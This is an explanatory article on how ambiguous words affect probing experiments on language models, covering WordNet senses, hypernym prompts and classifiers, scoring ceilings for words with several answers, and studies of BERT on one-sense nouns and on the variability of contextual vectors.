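# Ambiguous words in probing experiments on language models: one-sense words, example sentences and the alternatives

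## Word senses, probes and how ambiguity enters a score

Probing means testing a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words, to find out what it has learned about language. Much of this work concerns the meanings of words and the relations between them. To test whether a model has learned that a robin is a kind of bird, a researcher can give it the text "A robin is a ..." and look at the word it supplies. The word "orange" is harder to test because it names both a fruit and a color. The researcher usually has one of these meanings in mind, but the model has no way to determine which. A wrong answer may then mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that its answer fits the other meaning.

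### Senses, and how WordNet lists them

A word sense is one of the meanings of a word. In *WordNet*, Miller (1995) defined a word as a pair (f, s), where f is a form (a string of letters or sounds) and s is a sense. The same form can appear in several pairs. A word with more than one sense is called polysemous, and a word with only one is called monosemous, or a one-sense word.

Linguists often divide ambiguous words further by whether their senses are related. In their survey *Polysemy*, Haber and Poesio (2024) use "match" as an example of homonymy, since the match that burns the carpet and the match that goes into overtime share a name by accident. "School" is their example of polysemy in the narrower sense, since the building, the administration and the institution are all aspects of one concept. The boundary is vague, because people disagree about which meanings are related and a word's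 history doesn't always settle it. Haber and Poesio cite one estimate that 40% of frequent English words are polysemous and another that only about 4% of English words have unrelated meanings. Computational work has mostly ignored the distinction and treats all words with several listed senses alike.

The list is nearly always WordNet, a database of English that Miller and colleagues built at Princeton. It groups words that share a sense into sets of synonyms, and most sets have a short definition, called a gloss. Pointers connect the sets. The most important pointer here leads to the hypernym, the more general term. According to WordNet's glossary, Y is a hypernym of X if X is a kind of Y, and X is then a hyponym of Y. The relation also holds across several steps. A sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, so "plant" is also a hypernym of "sugar maple".

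Cloud WordNet Browser's *Synonyms/Hypernyms (Ordered by Estimated Frequency) of noun orange* (2024) shows what an entry looks like. The noun has five senses (the meanings below are shortened):

| Sense of "orange" | Meaning | Next term up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the round citrus fruit | citrus fruit |
| 2 | the color between red and yellow | chromatic color |
| 3 | the tree that bears the fruit | citrus tree |
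| 4 | a pigment that produces the color | pigment |
| 5 | a river in South Africa | river |

The count of five depends partly on which senses the editors chose to include. Open English Wordnet, a separate version of the database, lists four noun senses for "orange" and leaves out the river.

According to the WordNet 3.0 statistics on a manual page that Ubuntu hosts, 101,863 nouns have one sense and 15,935 have several, so only about 14% of the nouns are ambiguous. Yet Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, describe most target words (the words that a probe is about) as ambiguous, whatever source the tester draws them from. Both can be true because a count of entries gives an obscure technical term the same weight as "school", whereas testers tend to pick everyday words, which have more senses.

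### A text to complete, or a classifier to train

Prompt-based probing is one of two kinds of probing. The tester writes a template with two slots, such as "A [word] is a [answer]", puts the target word in the first slot and leaves the second empty. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score for the empty slot, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The tester then ranks the words by probability and compares the top of the list with an answer key.

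The words a model can use to make its guess depend on its training. A masked model such as BERT, which dates from 2018 and appears in most of the early studies, learned to fill gaps in sentences using the words on both sides. A causal model such as GPT or Llama learned to predict the next word using only the words before it. A masked model can therefore complete "a ..., such as a robin", while a causal model needs the gap at the end. Cao and colleagues tested both types and ended every prompt with the gap to keep the comparison fair.

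The robin example comes from *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019), which used 18 nouns and nine categories from a psychological experiment. For "A robin is a", the larger of two BERT models ranked "bird" first, followed by "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon". Small changes in wording can change the predictions considerably. The same model's top two predictions were "hammer" and "tool" after "A hammer is a", but "object" and "instrument" after "A hammer is an". In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) argued from this kind of dependence on wording that a prompt gives a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains, since a different wording might have produced the answer.

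The usual score is precision at 1 (P@1), the share of probes for which the tester counts the model's first answer as correct. Precision at 5 often means the share of probes for which the expected answer is among the model's top five, though the name sometimes refers to the share of those five answers that are correct. Under the first meaning, scores at 1 and at 5 can differ greatly. On Ettinger's 18 nouns, the smaller BERT model scored 38.9% at 1 and 100% at 5, and every miss at 1 repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy". A miss under P@1 is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, even when ambiguity isn't a factor.

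The other kind of probe, the probing classifier, skips the model's answers and works on its internal vectors. A model represents each word in a sentence as a long list of numbers, and because those numbers depend on the rest of the sentence, the list is a contextual vector: "orange" gets one vector in a sentence about juice and a different one in a sentence about paint. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, built a typical classifier for hypernyms in three steps:

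1. They took a pair of words, say "skyscraper" and "building", found a Wikipedia sentence for each, ran the sentences through BERT and kept the vectors w1 and w2 of the two words.
2. They joined w1 and w2 end to end with their difference, w2 − w1, and their product, number by number.
3. They fed the result to a small neural network with a yes-or-no output and trained it on pairs with known answers: yes for "skyscraper" and "building", no for "skyscraper" and "vehicle".

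The tester then tries the trained classifier on pairs it has not seen. Good performance is usually taken to mean that the model has learned information relevant to the property, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains. But the result also depends on the classifier and its training data. In *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, Hanna and Mareček (2021) point out that a classifier can learn the task by itself, and that a model can hold information in its vectors without using it to predict anything. They used prompting instead, which needs no second model.

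### Where the ambiguity gets in

Ambiguity can affect a score through the model's reading of the word. A bare prompt such as "A bass is a ..." doesn't indicate whether the tester means the fish or the instrument, so the model has to rely on its training, where one sense is often much more frequent than the other. Ettinger found "bass" in the original list of nouns and replaced it with "salmon".

There is some direct evidence that models favour a word's more frequent sense. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) studied "may", which can express permission or likelihood, and "must", which can express obligation ("you must go") or likelihood ("that must be her"). They averaged a model's vectors for each sense over labelled sentences, then assigned each new occurrence to the nearer average. On sentences without preceding conversation, this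 method, using GPT-2's vectors, correctly classified 99% of the likelihood uses of "may" but only 26% of the permission uses. For "must", it correctly classified 99% of the obligation uses and 8% of the likelihood uses. This matches written American English, where "may" mostly expresses likelihood and "must" mostly expresses obligation.

This pattern concerns only two verbs, and it was found in vectors, not completions. It also didn't appear in RoBERTa, a masked model that got at least 87% right on each of the four uses in the same sentences. One likely reason is that GPT-2 is causal, so its vector for "may" reflects only the words before it, while RoBERTa's also reflects the words after it.

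Current models are good at telling word senses apart when they have context. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, gave models a sentence together with WordNet's list of senses for a word in it, and the best model picked the right sense 95.6% of the time. So the trouble with a bare prompt probably comes less from the model's ability than from the prompt leaving the sense open. WordNet is also part of the problem. When three expert lexicographers reviewed the hard cases in that study, their agreement was 0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If experts can't agree which sense a sentence uses, the "intended sense" of a test item is somewhat arbitrary for the finest distinctions.

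Ambiguity also affects scores through the answer key. If the key for "bass" lists only "fish", a model that answers "instrument" scores zero, just as it would for an unrelated word, even though "instrument" is correct for another sense of "bass".

Ambiguity also affects classifiers. If the data label "orange" and "fruit" as a correct pair, but the vector for "orange" comes from a sentence about the color of a door, the label and the vector refer to different senses. The classifier learns from a mismatched example if the pair is in the training set, and loses a point if it is in the test set.

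### The "orange" example in numbers

Whether putting both answers in the key fixes the problem depends largely on how the tester does it. Cao and colleagues describe a scoring method in which "orange" appears as two test items, one with the answer "fruit" and the other with "color". Both items use the same prompt, so the model gives the same first answer to each. Only the first answer counts, so the model can get at most one of the two items right.

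| What the model does with "orange" | Item with key "fruit" | Item with key "color" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows both, ranks "fruit" first | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| knows both, ranks "color" first | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| knows only "fruit" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| knows neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that has learned both answers scores 0.5 whichever it puts first, the same as a model that has learned only one. If a word has n different answers and the tester makes each a separate item, the model's single first answer can match at most one of the n keys, so its average for that word can't exceed 1/n, or 0.25 for four answers.

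This loss lowers the maximum score for the whole test. Suppose a test has 100 items, of which 80 belong to words with one answer each and 20 belong to ten words with two answers each. A perfect model gets 80 + 10 = 90 points, so the maximum is 0.9, and a reader who assumes it is 1 will underrate every model. This maximum holds only if all of a word's items use the same prompt. Hanna and Mareček also tried prompts that name a second word, and next to "purple" only the "color" answer for "orange" makes sense. With such prompts, a word's two items can have different texts, so a model could in principle get both right.

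Petroni and colleagues had already avoided the ceiling in their tests of factual knowledge. Before ranking the answers for an item, they removed the other answers they knew to be valid. For "orange" this would mean removing "color" when the key is "fruit", and "fruit" when the key is "color". A model that ranks the two words first and second then scores 1 on both items, while a model that ranks "fruit" first but "color" far down still averages 0.5, so the score distinguishes the two models again. The method depends on the list of valid answers, because a correct answer missing from the list can still outrank the key.

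Ambiguity causes only part of this. Hanna and Mareček mention "oak", which is both a tree and a plant in the same sense. Two items for "oak" would also have a ceiling of 0.5, and distinguishing senses would not raise it.

### Knowledge about a form and knowledge about a sense

How to score an ambiguous word depends on what the researcher wants to measure. If the aim is to find what a model associates with a word form, such as the string "orange", a bare prompt works quite well. "Fruit" and "color" are then both right, and whichever comes first suggests which use of the word is stronger for the model.

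The researcher may instead want to test a particular sense, for example whether the model has learned that orange is a color. The test then has to make the sense clear before the model answers, and the answer key has to contain only the answers for that sense. The bare prompt does neither. If the model answers "fruit", the researcher learns almost nothing about whether it has learned the color sense.

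WordNet's hypernym links connect senses, but a prompt contains only a word form, so errors can arise when links are turned into prompts. Cao and colleagues give the example of "conclusion" and "ending", where "conclusion" is a kind of "ending" in one pair of senses and a synonym of it in another. If only the forms are considered, both relations hold. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they score forms, as is common, and that they would benefit from being able to score senses. Scoring forms is acceptable as long as readers don't take the result as a measure of what the model knows about each sense.

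Researchers have dealt with the ambiguity in several ways. Ravichander and colleagues tested only nouns with a single sense in WordNet. In some experiments, Hanna and Mareček put an example sentence before the question, chosen to show the target word in the intended sense. Cao and colleagues accepted the answers for every sense, pooled into one relatum set. For classifiers, a tester can take the word's vector from a sentence in which annotators have labelled the sense. The tester can also average the word's vectors over many sentences, or sort them into clusters that may correspond to its senses. Another option is to replace the word with its definition, so that the ambiguous form never reaches the model.

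## Testing only words with one sense: the 2020 study of hypernyms in BERT

The simplest way to deal with ambiguous words is to leave them out of the test. Ravichander and colleagues did this in December 2020, when they asked whether BERT's success at naming hypernyms reflected general knowledge or was limited to a few easy questions. BERT is now an old model, so its scores are mostly of historical interest, but the design is still worth studying because removing the ambiguous words also changed the test in other ways.

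### From 18 nouns to 576

Ettinger had concluded that BERT is "very strong at associating nouns with hypernyms", based on 18 prompts, two for each of nine categories: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable. The nouns came from a 1983 experiment in which Fischler and colleagues measured people's brain responses to true and false sentences about things such as robins and hammers. Such an experiment presumably requires words that everybody knows.

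Ravichander and colleagues kept the nine categories and searched WordNet for more hyponyms of each. They accepted only nouns that weren't names and had a single sense in WordNet. This gave them 576 target words, among them "aircraft", "bumblebee", "yacht" and "imaret" (a hospice for pilgrims in Turkey). The categories were no longer equal in size. The largest contained 132 words, so a model that always answered with that category would score 22.92%, compared with 11.11% on the original 18 words.

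Ravichander and colleagues scored BERT's completions in two ways. In the open-vocabulary test, as in Ettinger's study, the model could answer with any word in its vocabulary. They thought this might be unfair, because a word has many correct hypernyms and the answer key listed only one. So they also ran a closed test, in which they took the most probable of the nine category words as BERT's answer.

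| Test | 18 original nouns | 576 one-sense nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Any word allowed, first answer correct | 38.89% | 23.09% |
| Any word allowed, correct answer in the top five | 100% | 48.96% |
| Choice among nine categories | 100% | 67.53% |
| Choice among nine categories, plural wording | 77.78% | 44.1% |
| Correct in both singular and plural | 77.78% | 36.63% |
| Always choosing the largest category | 11.11% | 22.92% |

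In their review of earlier work, Cao and colleagues give an accuracy of around 0.40 for Ettinger's study and 0.68 for this one. These scores aren't comparable, because 0.40 is an open-vocabulary score and 0.68 is for a choice among nine words. When both sets are scored the same way, BERT does worse on the larger set in all five of its tests in the table.

### Plurals, sentences and a classifier

The plural test checked whether BERT was consistent, since a person who knows that a robin is a bird also knows that robins are birds. Ravichander and colleagues made each prompt plural ("Robins are ..."), along with the nine category words. BERT got 44.1% of the 576 plural prompts right. It chose correctly in both wordings for 36.63% of the words, only in the singular for 30.9% and only in the plural for 7.4%. Some errors involved very common words. For example, its first choice for "cars are" was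 "trees".

Part of the gap may come from the article in the singular prompts, which always fits the answer, as in "A bumblebee is an ...". "Insect" is the only one of the nine categories that begins with a vowel, so "an" reveals the answer for every insect. Ettinger had already found BERT extremely good at using this cue. The plural prompts have no article, and there BERT preferred "birds" for bumblebees and "fish" for bedbugs. The article can't explain the result for cars, but the singular score for insects partly measures BERT's grasp of grammar.

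Another test used real sentences. For 186 of the words, Ravichander and colleagues found a Wikipedia sentence containing the word, replaced the word with a gap and had BERT choose among the nine categories. In their example, "A robin perches in its nest" becomes "A ... perches in its nest". They selected the sentences by hand, with three requirements:

- The category had to fit the gap. A sentence in which the New York Public Library is built in the 1890s allows "building", but one in which it fires somebody doesn't.
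- The other categories had to fit badly. A charity's efforts "to save the robin" would fail, since a charity might also save an insect.
- The sentence had to stay true with the more general word. If the largest salmon caught in a lake measured 150 cm, it doesn't follow that the largest fish did.

BERT scored 73.66% on these sentences and 67.53% on the bare prompts, but the scores aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't show that context helped. The sentences covered only 186 of the 576 words, and those 186 are less evenly spread over the categories. Always choosing the largest category scores 31.72% on them and 22.92% on the full set. BERT's lead over that baseline is smaller with the sentences, at 41.9 points compared with 44.6. On the original 18 nouns, BERT scored 66.67% with the sentences and 100% with the bare prompts.

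The tasks also differ. The sentence replaces the prompt and omits the target word, so "robin" is not in BERT's input. BERT has to infer from the perching and the nest that the missing word probably names a bird, which it could do without having learned anything about robins. Hanna and Mareček later used a different kind of test, in which they placed an example sentence before an intact question.

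The last experiment used a probing classifier on pairs of words from the same set. For wrong pairs, Ravichander and colleagues chose a category from the same broad group (animals, plants or objects), so that the classifier couldn't rely on general similarity. Half the pairs were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They then split the data in two ways. In one, the classifier had seen the test hypernyms during training but not the more specific words. In the other, both words of every test pair were new to it.

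| Input to the classifier | Hypernym seen in training, specific word new | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's vectors for both words | 92.81% | 58.48% |
| Best fixed vectors for both words | 62.46% | 58.15% |
| BERT's vector for the hypernym only | 48.36% | 47.48% |

The fixed vectors come from older methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors did far better than these with familiar hypernyms, but no better with new ones. The bottom row rules out the explanation that the classifier only learned which hypernyms are usually correct. It more likely learned to recognise members of particular categories, such as birds or tools, without learning a general test for "is a kind of" that it could apply to new categories. Of its errors, 79.4% were pairs that it wrongly accepted.

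The 92.81% and the 58.48% come from the same model, the same kind of classifier and the same pool of one-sense words. A tester who reported only the higher figure would have had good grounds for saying that BERT's vectors encode hypernymy. Restricting the words deals with ambiguity but leaves other questions about a probe open, such as how to split the data.

### What the restriction gains

There is a strong case for testing only one-sense words. If "bumblebee" has a single sense, the answer key can't contain the answer for one sense while the model responds to another. Accuracy on the word also isn't capped at 1/n, as it is when a tester splits a word's n senses into separate items. The prompt can stay as short as "A bumblebee is an ...", with no added text that might influence the answer. And if the model gets the word wrong, a misread sense can't be the cause.

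The gain is perhaps even greater for a classifier, because every occurrence of the word has the same sense and so any sentence containing it will do. Nobody has to label the sentences, and the tester can take as many as needed from Wikipedia. The filter only requires a lookup in WordNet.

Some ambiguity remains because the filter covers only the target words, and several of the hypernyms are ambiguous. "Building" can mean a structure or the activity of putting one up, and a Wikipedia sentence used to get the word's vector could use either sense. This hardly matters in the choice among nine categories, since the other options make the meaning clear, but it could matter for the classifier.

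A word with only one sense in WordNet can still have other uses. *Don't Neglect the Obvious* (Loureiro and Camacho-Collados, 2020) gives the example of "inception", which has a single sense in WordNet but is also the title of a film. Loureiro and Camacho-Collados collected sentences for one-sense words automatically and used software that recognises names to remove such cases. Ravichander and colleagues left names out of their list of target words, but an ordinary noun on the list can still double as a title.

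A word with one sense can still have more than one right answer. For "A bedbug is an ...", BERT's first answer was "animal" and its second was "insect". A bedbug is an animal, but the answer key had only "insect", so the open-vocabulary score counts this as a miss. Ravichander and colleagues checked a sample of 50 wrong answers and found that 14% were valid hypernyms from outside the nine categories. If that rate held for all the misses, BERT's first answer would have been right about 34% of the time instead of 23%. The estimate is rough because it depends on seven answers, but it suggests that the incomplete key lowered BERT's score considerably, even though the test words had only one sense.

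### Which words the filter removes

Restricting the test to words with one sense excludes only about 14% of WordNet's nouns. But according to WordNet's *wnstats* page, those nouns have 2.79 senses each on average and account for 44,449 of the 146,312 noun senses, or 30%. The same restriction would exclude almost half of the verbs, since 5,252 of 11,529 have several senses.

Most words in WordNet have only one sense, but ambiguous words are more common in running text. Loureiro and Camacho-Collados counted about 116,000 one-sense words in WordNet and 30,000 ambiguous ones, so one-sense words make up 79% of the entries. SemCor, a collection of English texts in which annotators labelled words by hand with their WordNet senses, has 27,883 labelled occurrences of one-sense words and 198,153 of ambiguous ones, so the one-sense share is only 12%. The 12% figure covers all parts of speech, so the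 share for nouns alone may be different.

This is because most one-sense words are very rare. Loureiro and Camacho-Collados searched more than 53 gigabytes of web text and Wikipedia for examples of them and found none for about 17%, partly because they discarded anything that looked like a name.

Frequent words, by contrast, tend to have many senses. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf described this pattern in 1945, and it is now known as the meaning-frequency law. He derived a formula for it,

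m ≈ f^δ, with δ around 0.5,

where m is the number of a word's meanings and f is its frequency. With δ at 0.5, a word that occurs 100 times as often as another should have about ten times as many meanings. Zipf never tested this equation directly. Casas, Hernández-Fernández and colleagues (2019), in *Polysemy and Brevity versus Frequency in Language*, tested the general pattern by comparing the number of senses in WordNet with how often words occur in Wikipedia and in recorded conversations between children and adults. For English, the correlation was positive in every test they ran. They also fitted a curve to the words that adults used in the conversations. It gives an average of about 15 senses for the hundred most frequent words and about 6 for the words ranked from 1,901 to 2,000.

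Words with more senses tend to be more frequent partly because the frequency of a form is the sum of the frequencies of its senses. A count of "orange", for example, includes its uses in texts about fruit and in texts about paint. Frequent words may plausibly also gain more senses, since people who need a name for something new often extend a word they already use a lot. *The origins of Zipf's meaning-frequency law* (2018) derives the law from a more abstract model, a network that links each word to a number of meanings and each meaning to a number of words.

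Selecting words with only one sense also tends to select less common words. "Car" would be excluded because it can also mean a railway carriage or the cabin of a lift, while "imaret" and "penknife" pass. The set does contain familiar words such as "yacht" and "bumblebee", but a tester who wants several hundred one-sense nouns from nine everyday categories has to include many less obvious words.

### How rare words affected the answers

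BERT often seems to hardly know the words it gets wrong in the larger set. In the sample of 50 wrong answers, 30% were very general terms, often the name of a part of speech, as in "An imaret is a noun". Another 12% repeated a piece of the target word, as in "A penknife is a pen". Ravichander and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned this from true sentences of the same form, such as "a steamboat is a boat". Another 17 answers (34%) had no apparent cause, though three of them were "horse" and two were "dog", for words unrelated to either. Only 10% of the wrong answers repeated the whole target word, whereas all of BERT's wrong answers on Ettinger's 18 nouns did.

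Schick and Schütze (2019), in *Rare Words*, had found the same default answers a year earlier. They built a test from WordNet relations to compare rare and frequent words, and found that BERT's performance depended strongly on frequency. For "A lime is a", its top three answers were "lime", "lemon" and "fruit". For "A kumquat is a", they were "noun", "horse" and "dog". Schick and Schütze didn't limit their test to one-sense words, and for hypernyms they accepted answers for a word's two most frequent senses. Rarity can therefore produce these errors even without a one-sense filter, so an answer like "noun" for "imaret" is better evidence about rare words than about words with one sense.

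One technical reason is that BERT has separate vectors only for fairly common words. It breaks other words into pieces and has to build their meaning from the parts, which would also help explain an answer like "pen" for "penknife".

Ravichander and colleagues checked the effect of word frequency within their own set. The words that BERT classified correctly occurred 5,098 times in Wikipedia on average, and the others 4,360 times. This 17% difference is statistically significant but not very big. Averages are also a poor guide here, because a handful of very common words can dominate them. The numbers support the claim that frequency mattered, but they don't show that it explains most of the errors.

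Ravichander and colleagues found a larger difference when they checked which pairs appear in Wikipedia in the exact pattern of the prompt, "[word] is a [hypernym]". BERT got 78.34% of those pairs right. They suspected that BERT was largely recalling statements it had seen in training. They may be right, but common words have more chances than rare ones to occur in the pattern, so this result and the frequency result may partly reflect the same effect.

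### Why the scores fell

The results don't support the idea that scores were lower on the 576 nouns because these were restricted to words with one sense. Removing ambiguous words should make a test easier, if it has any effect, because it removes one source of error. The 18 nouns weren't filtered this way. Ettinger had replaced "bass" but kept "car" and "hammer", which also have more than one meaning, and BERT still had the right category in its top five predictions for all 18.

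Chance could explain the fall from 38.89% on the 18 original items to 23.09% on the larger set. The first score means seven correct answers, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 61%. But chance doesn't explain the fall in the top-five score from 100% to 48.96%. If BERT's true rate were 48.96%, the probability of succeeding on 18 out of 18 randomly chosen items would be less than one in 300,000, so the original nouns must have been easier for it.

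The 18 nouns were easier for other methods too. Ravichander and colleagues also ran the choice among nine categories with fixed vectors, picking the category whose vector was closest to the target word's. Between the 18 nouns and the 576, word2vec's score dropped from 83.33% to 60.59% and GloVe's from 88.89% to 58.16%. These methods don't read a prompt, so prompt wording can't explain the drops. They also merge all the senses of a word into one vector, so they should have benefited more than BERT from a set without ambiguous words. If they benefited at all, something else about the new words outweighed the benefit.

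The best evidence comes from *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, in which Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) enlarged the same 18 probes without the one-sense restriction. They built one set of 770 sentence pairs from published lists of category members. For a second set, they had GPT-3, a larger model from OpenAI, write 750 pairs, and then removed the bad ones by hand. The smaller BERT model had the expected answer in its top five for 58.4% of the first set and 55.3% of the second, down from 100% on the original probes. The figure for the one-sense nouns was 48.96%. So most of the fall occurs even without filtering for senses.

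The remaining six to nine points can't safely be attributed to the filter, because the two new sets had more categories than the original nine and took their words from different sources. Their answer keys were also hard to match. When Shivagunde and colleagues gave people a sample of 100 sentences from the set based on published lists, their one-word answers matched the key only 58.5% of the time.

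To measure the effect of testing only one-sense words, a tester would need one-sense and ambiguous words from the same categories, matched for frequency and put into the same prompts. Ravichander and colleagues had no ambiguous words in their larger set, and Shivagunde and colleagues didn't separate their words by number of senses.

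## Whether results on one-sense words carry over to other words

Ravichander and colleagues studied BERT using 576 one-sense nouns, but many everyday nouns have several senses. The findings apply to nouns with several senses only if models handle both kinds of word in much the same way. The evidence so far suggests that models handle them somewhat differently. BERT's vectors for one-sense words vary less from sentence to sentence than its vectors for other words, and in two tests that use a single vector per word, scores fall as the number of senses rises. Word frequency explains some of this, but it's hard to tell how much.

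### How much a word's vectors vary

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, compared the two kinds of word using self-similarity, a measure from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019). It relies on the cosine of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A word's self-similarity is the average cosine between its vectors in different sentences:

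SelfSim(w) = [sum of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i ≠ j] / (n² − n),

where x₁ to xₙ are the vectors of the word w in n sentences. BERT processes text in a series of steps called layers (12 in the version used here) and produces new vectors at each one, so a word has a separate self-similarity for each layer.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and a word's vectors in three sentences were (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosines of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, so the self-similarity is 0.79. If the third sentence used the word in a different sense and its vector were (0, 1), the cosines would be 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and the self-similarity would fall to 0.47.

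A word's self-similarity means little by itself. According to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, the average cosine similarity between two words in GPT-2's last layer is almost 1, whether or not the words are related. Self-similarity is therefore useful mainly for comparing words within the same layer of the same model.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki took their English sentences from SemCor, where the senses are already labelled. They used 418 one-sense words and 418 polysemous words, all with at least ten occurrences, which would exclude a word as rare as "imaret". Each one-sense word got one sample of ten sentences, and each polysemous word got three:

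| Sample | How they chose the ten sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-sense word | at random | "hotel" |
| Polysemous word, one sense repeated | all with the same sense | "room" as part of a building |
| Polysemous word, random | at random; the most frequent sense makes up 71% on average | "room" as it happens to occur |
| Polysemous word, balanced | from each sense in turn; the most frequent sense makes up 47% | "room" as a chamber, as space and as opportunity |

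In English BERT, one-sense words had the highest self-similarity in every layer. The polysemous words followed in the order of the table, with the balanced sample lowest. Self-similarity fell through the earlier layers, as context changed the vectors more, and rose again to a peak in layer 11. Two older models, ELMo and context2vec, gave the same order, but context2vec's averages were close together, at 0.40, 0.38, 0.37 and 0.35.

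Words used in a mix of senses have varied vectors, as expected, but there is also a gap between one-sense words and polysemous words that keep the same sense in all ten sentences. Garí Soler and Apidianaki conclude that BERT picks up information during training about whether a word has several senses, and that this affects the word's vectors in any sentence. If they are right, "room" differs from "hotel" even when the context makes the meaning of "room" clear, so a tester can't make the two words equivalent just by choosing clear sentences.

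The gap was less consistent in other languages. For French, Spanish and Greek, Garí Soler and Apidianaki used sentences that software had labelled with senses, so the samples contain more errors. In the random sample, one-sense words still had significantly higher self-similarity than polysemous words in every layer of the model built for each language. The largest gap in any layer was 0.09 for the Spanish model but only 0.03 for the Greek one.

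### Is it the senses or the frequency?

The one-sense words in the English data were much less frequent than the polysemous ones, and frequent words had lower self-similarity. Few of the one-sense words were verbs, and verbs had lower self-similarity than other parts of speech. Either difference could produce a gap in self-similarity between the two groups that looks like an effect of ambiguity.

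Garí Soler and Apidianaki sorted the polysemous words into bands with two or three senses, four to six, and more than six. They then drew words from each band so that all bands had the same mix of frequencies, and did the same for parts of speech. In English BERT, the differences in self-similarity between bands shrank but remained significant in most layers, and self-similarity still fell as the number of senses rose. With frequency balanced, self-similarity in the French and Spanish models still distinguished one-sense words from the rest in at least one layer, but mostly no longer distinguished the bands from one another. In the Greek model, self-similarity did not follow the order of the bands.

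They also used the random sample to train a simple classifier that labels a word as one-sense or polysemous from the cosines between its vectors. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the word's frequency alone. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Language | Best accuracy from a BERT model's vectors | Accuracy from frequency alone |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.79 | 0.77 |
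| French | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Spanish | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Greek | 0.70 | 0.63 |

There were 126 test words per language, so the English difference is only two or three words. The comparison also favours the vectors, since each of their figures is the best of several combinations of model and input. The vectors beat frequency by a wider margin in a harder English task with four classes (one sense and the three bands), scoring 0.49 against 0.41 for frequency and 0.25 for guessing. Together with the balanced bands, this suggests that BERT's vectors contain some information about ambiguity beyond frequency. Still, frequency predicts whether an English word has one sense nearly as well as the vectors do.

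The balanced comparison used only the random sample, so it leaves open whether frequency explains the gap between "hotel" and "room" in a single sense. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on this. They took pairs of sentences that share a word, computed the cosine between BERT's two vectors for it, and used regression to separate the effects of frequency, number of senses, part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences ("carry" and "carries" are different forms). When both sentences used the word with the same meaning, each doubling of its frequency lowered the cosine by about 0.01. Doubling the number of senses lowered it by only 0.002, which wasn't significant. The effect of the number of senses was significant when the meanings differed.

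This makes the single-sense gap look more like an effect of frequency than of ambiguity. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Zhou and colleagues used a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, and Garí Soler and Apidianaki had found smaller gaps in that version.

Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Shades of meaning*, confirmed the broader pattern on a much larger collection of sentences. They used the larger BERT model to compute vectors for 641 words in about 2.6 million passages from the British National Corpus. The vectors of ambiguous words were more spread out, whether the words' meanings were related or not. In one set of words, the number of related senses had a much stronger effect than the number of unrelated meanings. Removing only homonyms such as "bark" would therefore leave much of the variation in place.

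Self-similarity can also miss differences that matter for a prompt. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) describes cases where a model's vectors for two uses of a word are similar but its predictions differ. The test pairs include "pen" in "The blue pen writes very smoothly" and "The large pen holds many pigs".

### Scores by number of meanings

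More varied vectors don't necessarily lead to worse answers. To find out whether ambiguity affects a score, the tester has to report the score separately for words with different numbers of senses. Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, did so in a test of whether language models arrange concepts in the same way as a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The test had four steps:

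1. They took one vector for each of 20,000 common English words from a language model.
2. They took a second vector for each word from a method such as TransE, which places the entries of the graph according to the links between them.
3. Using 80% of the words, they fitted a mapping that turns the first kind of vector into the second.
4. They applied the mapping to the remaining words and counted a success if the word's own graph vector was among the 50 nearest to the result.

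The table gives the success rates with TransE for the largest model of each family, by number of meanings in WordNet.

| Model | One meaning | Two or three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| ada-002 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 53.8% | 48.8% | 34.8% |
| BERT-base | 78.5% | 68.8% | 53.8% |

The order was the same with the two other sets of graph vectors, so one-sense words did best in all 12 comparisons. The group scores can be compared with each other but not with the score for all common words. For OPT, that score was only 52.9%, lower than in any of its three groups, probably because each group had fewer candidates to choose from. The group scores are all consistent with a test set of 400 words, whereas the full test set had 4,000, and it's easier to land among the nearest 50 out of 400 than out of 4,000.

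Christiansen and colleagues also say that some models, such as GPT-2, do better on words with two or three meanings than on one-sense words. They give no figures and cite earlier work on vision models. The later version of that work, *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023), maps image vectors to word vectors and doesn't show this pattern. The largest GPT-2 model did best on one-sense words with all three vision models. For OPT-30B and one of the vision models, the correct word was among the nearest 100 for 57.2% of one-sense words, 39.6% of words with two or three meanings and 25.4% of words with four or more.

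These large drops don't show that the models know less about ambiguous words, because both tests allow only one vector per word. Li and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over many sentences, and for a word with several senses the average may not represent any of them well. The graph also has only one entry per word, and that entry may be for a different sense from the one that dominates the model's vector.

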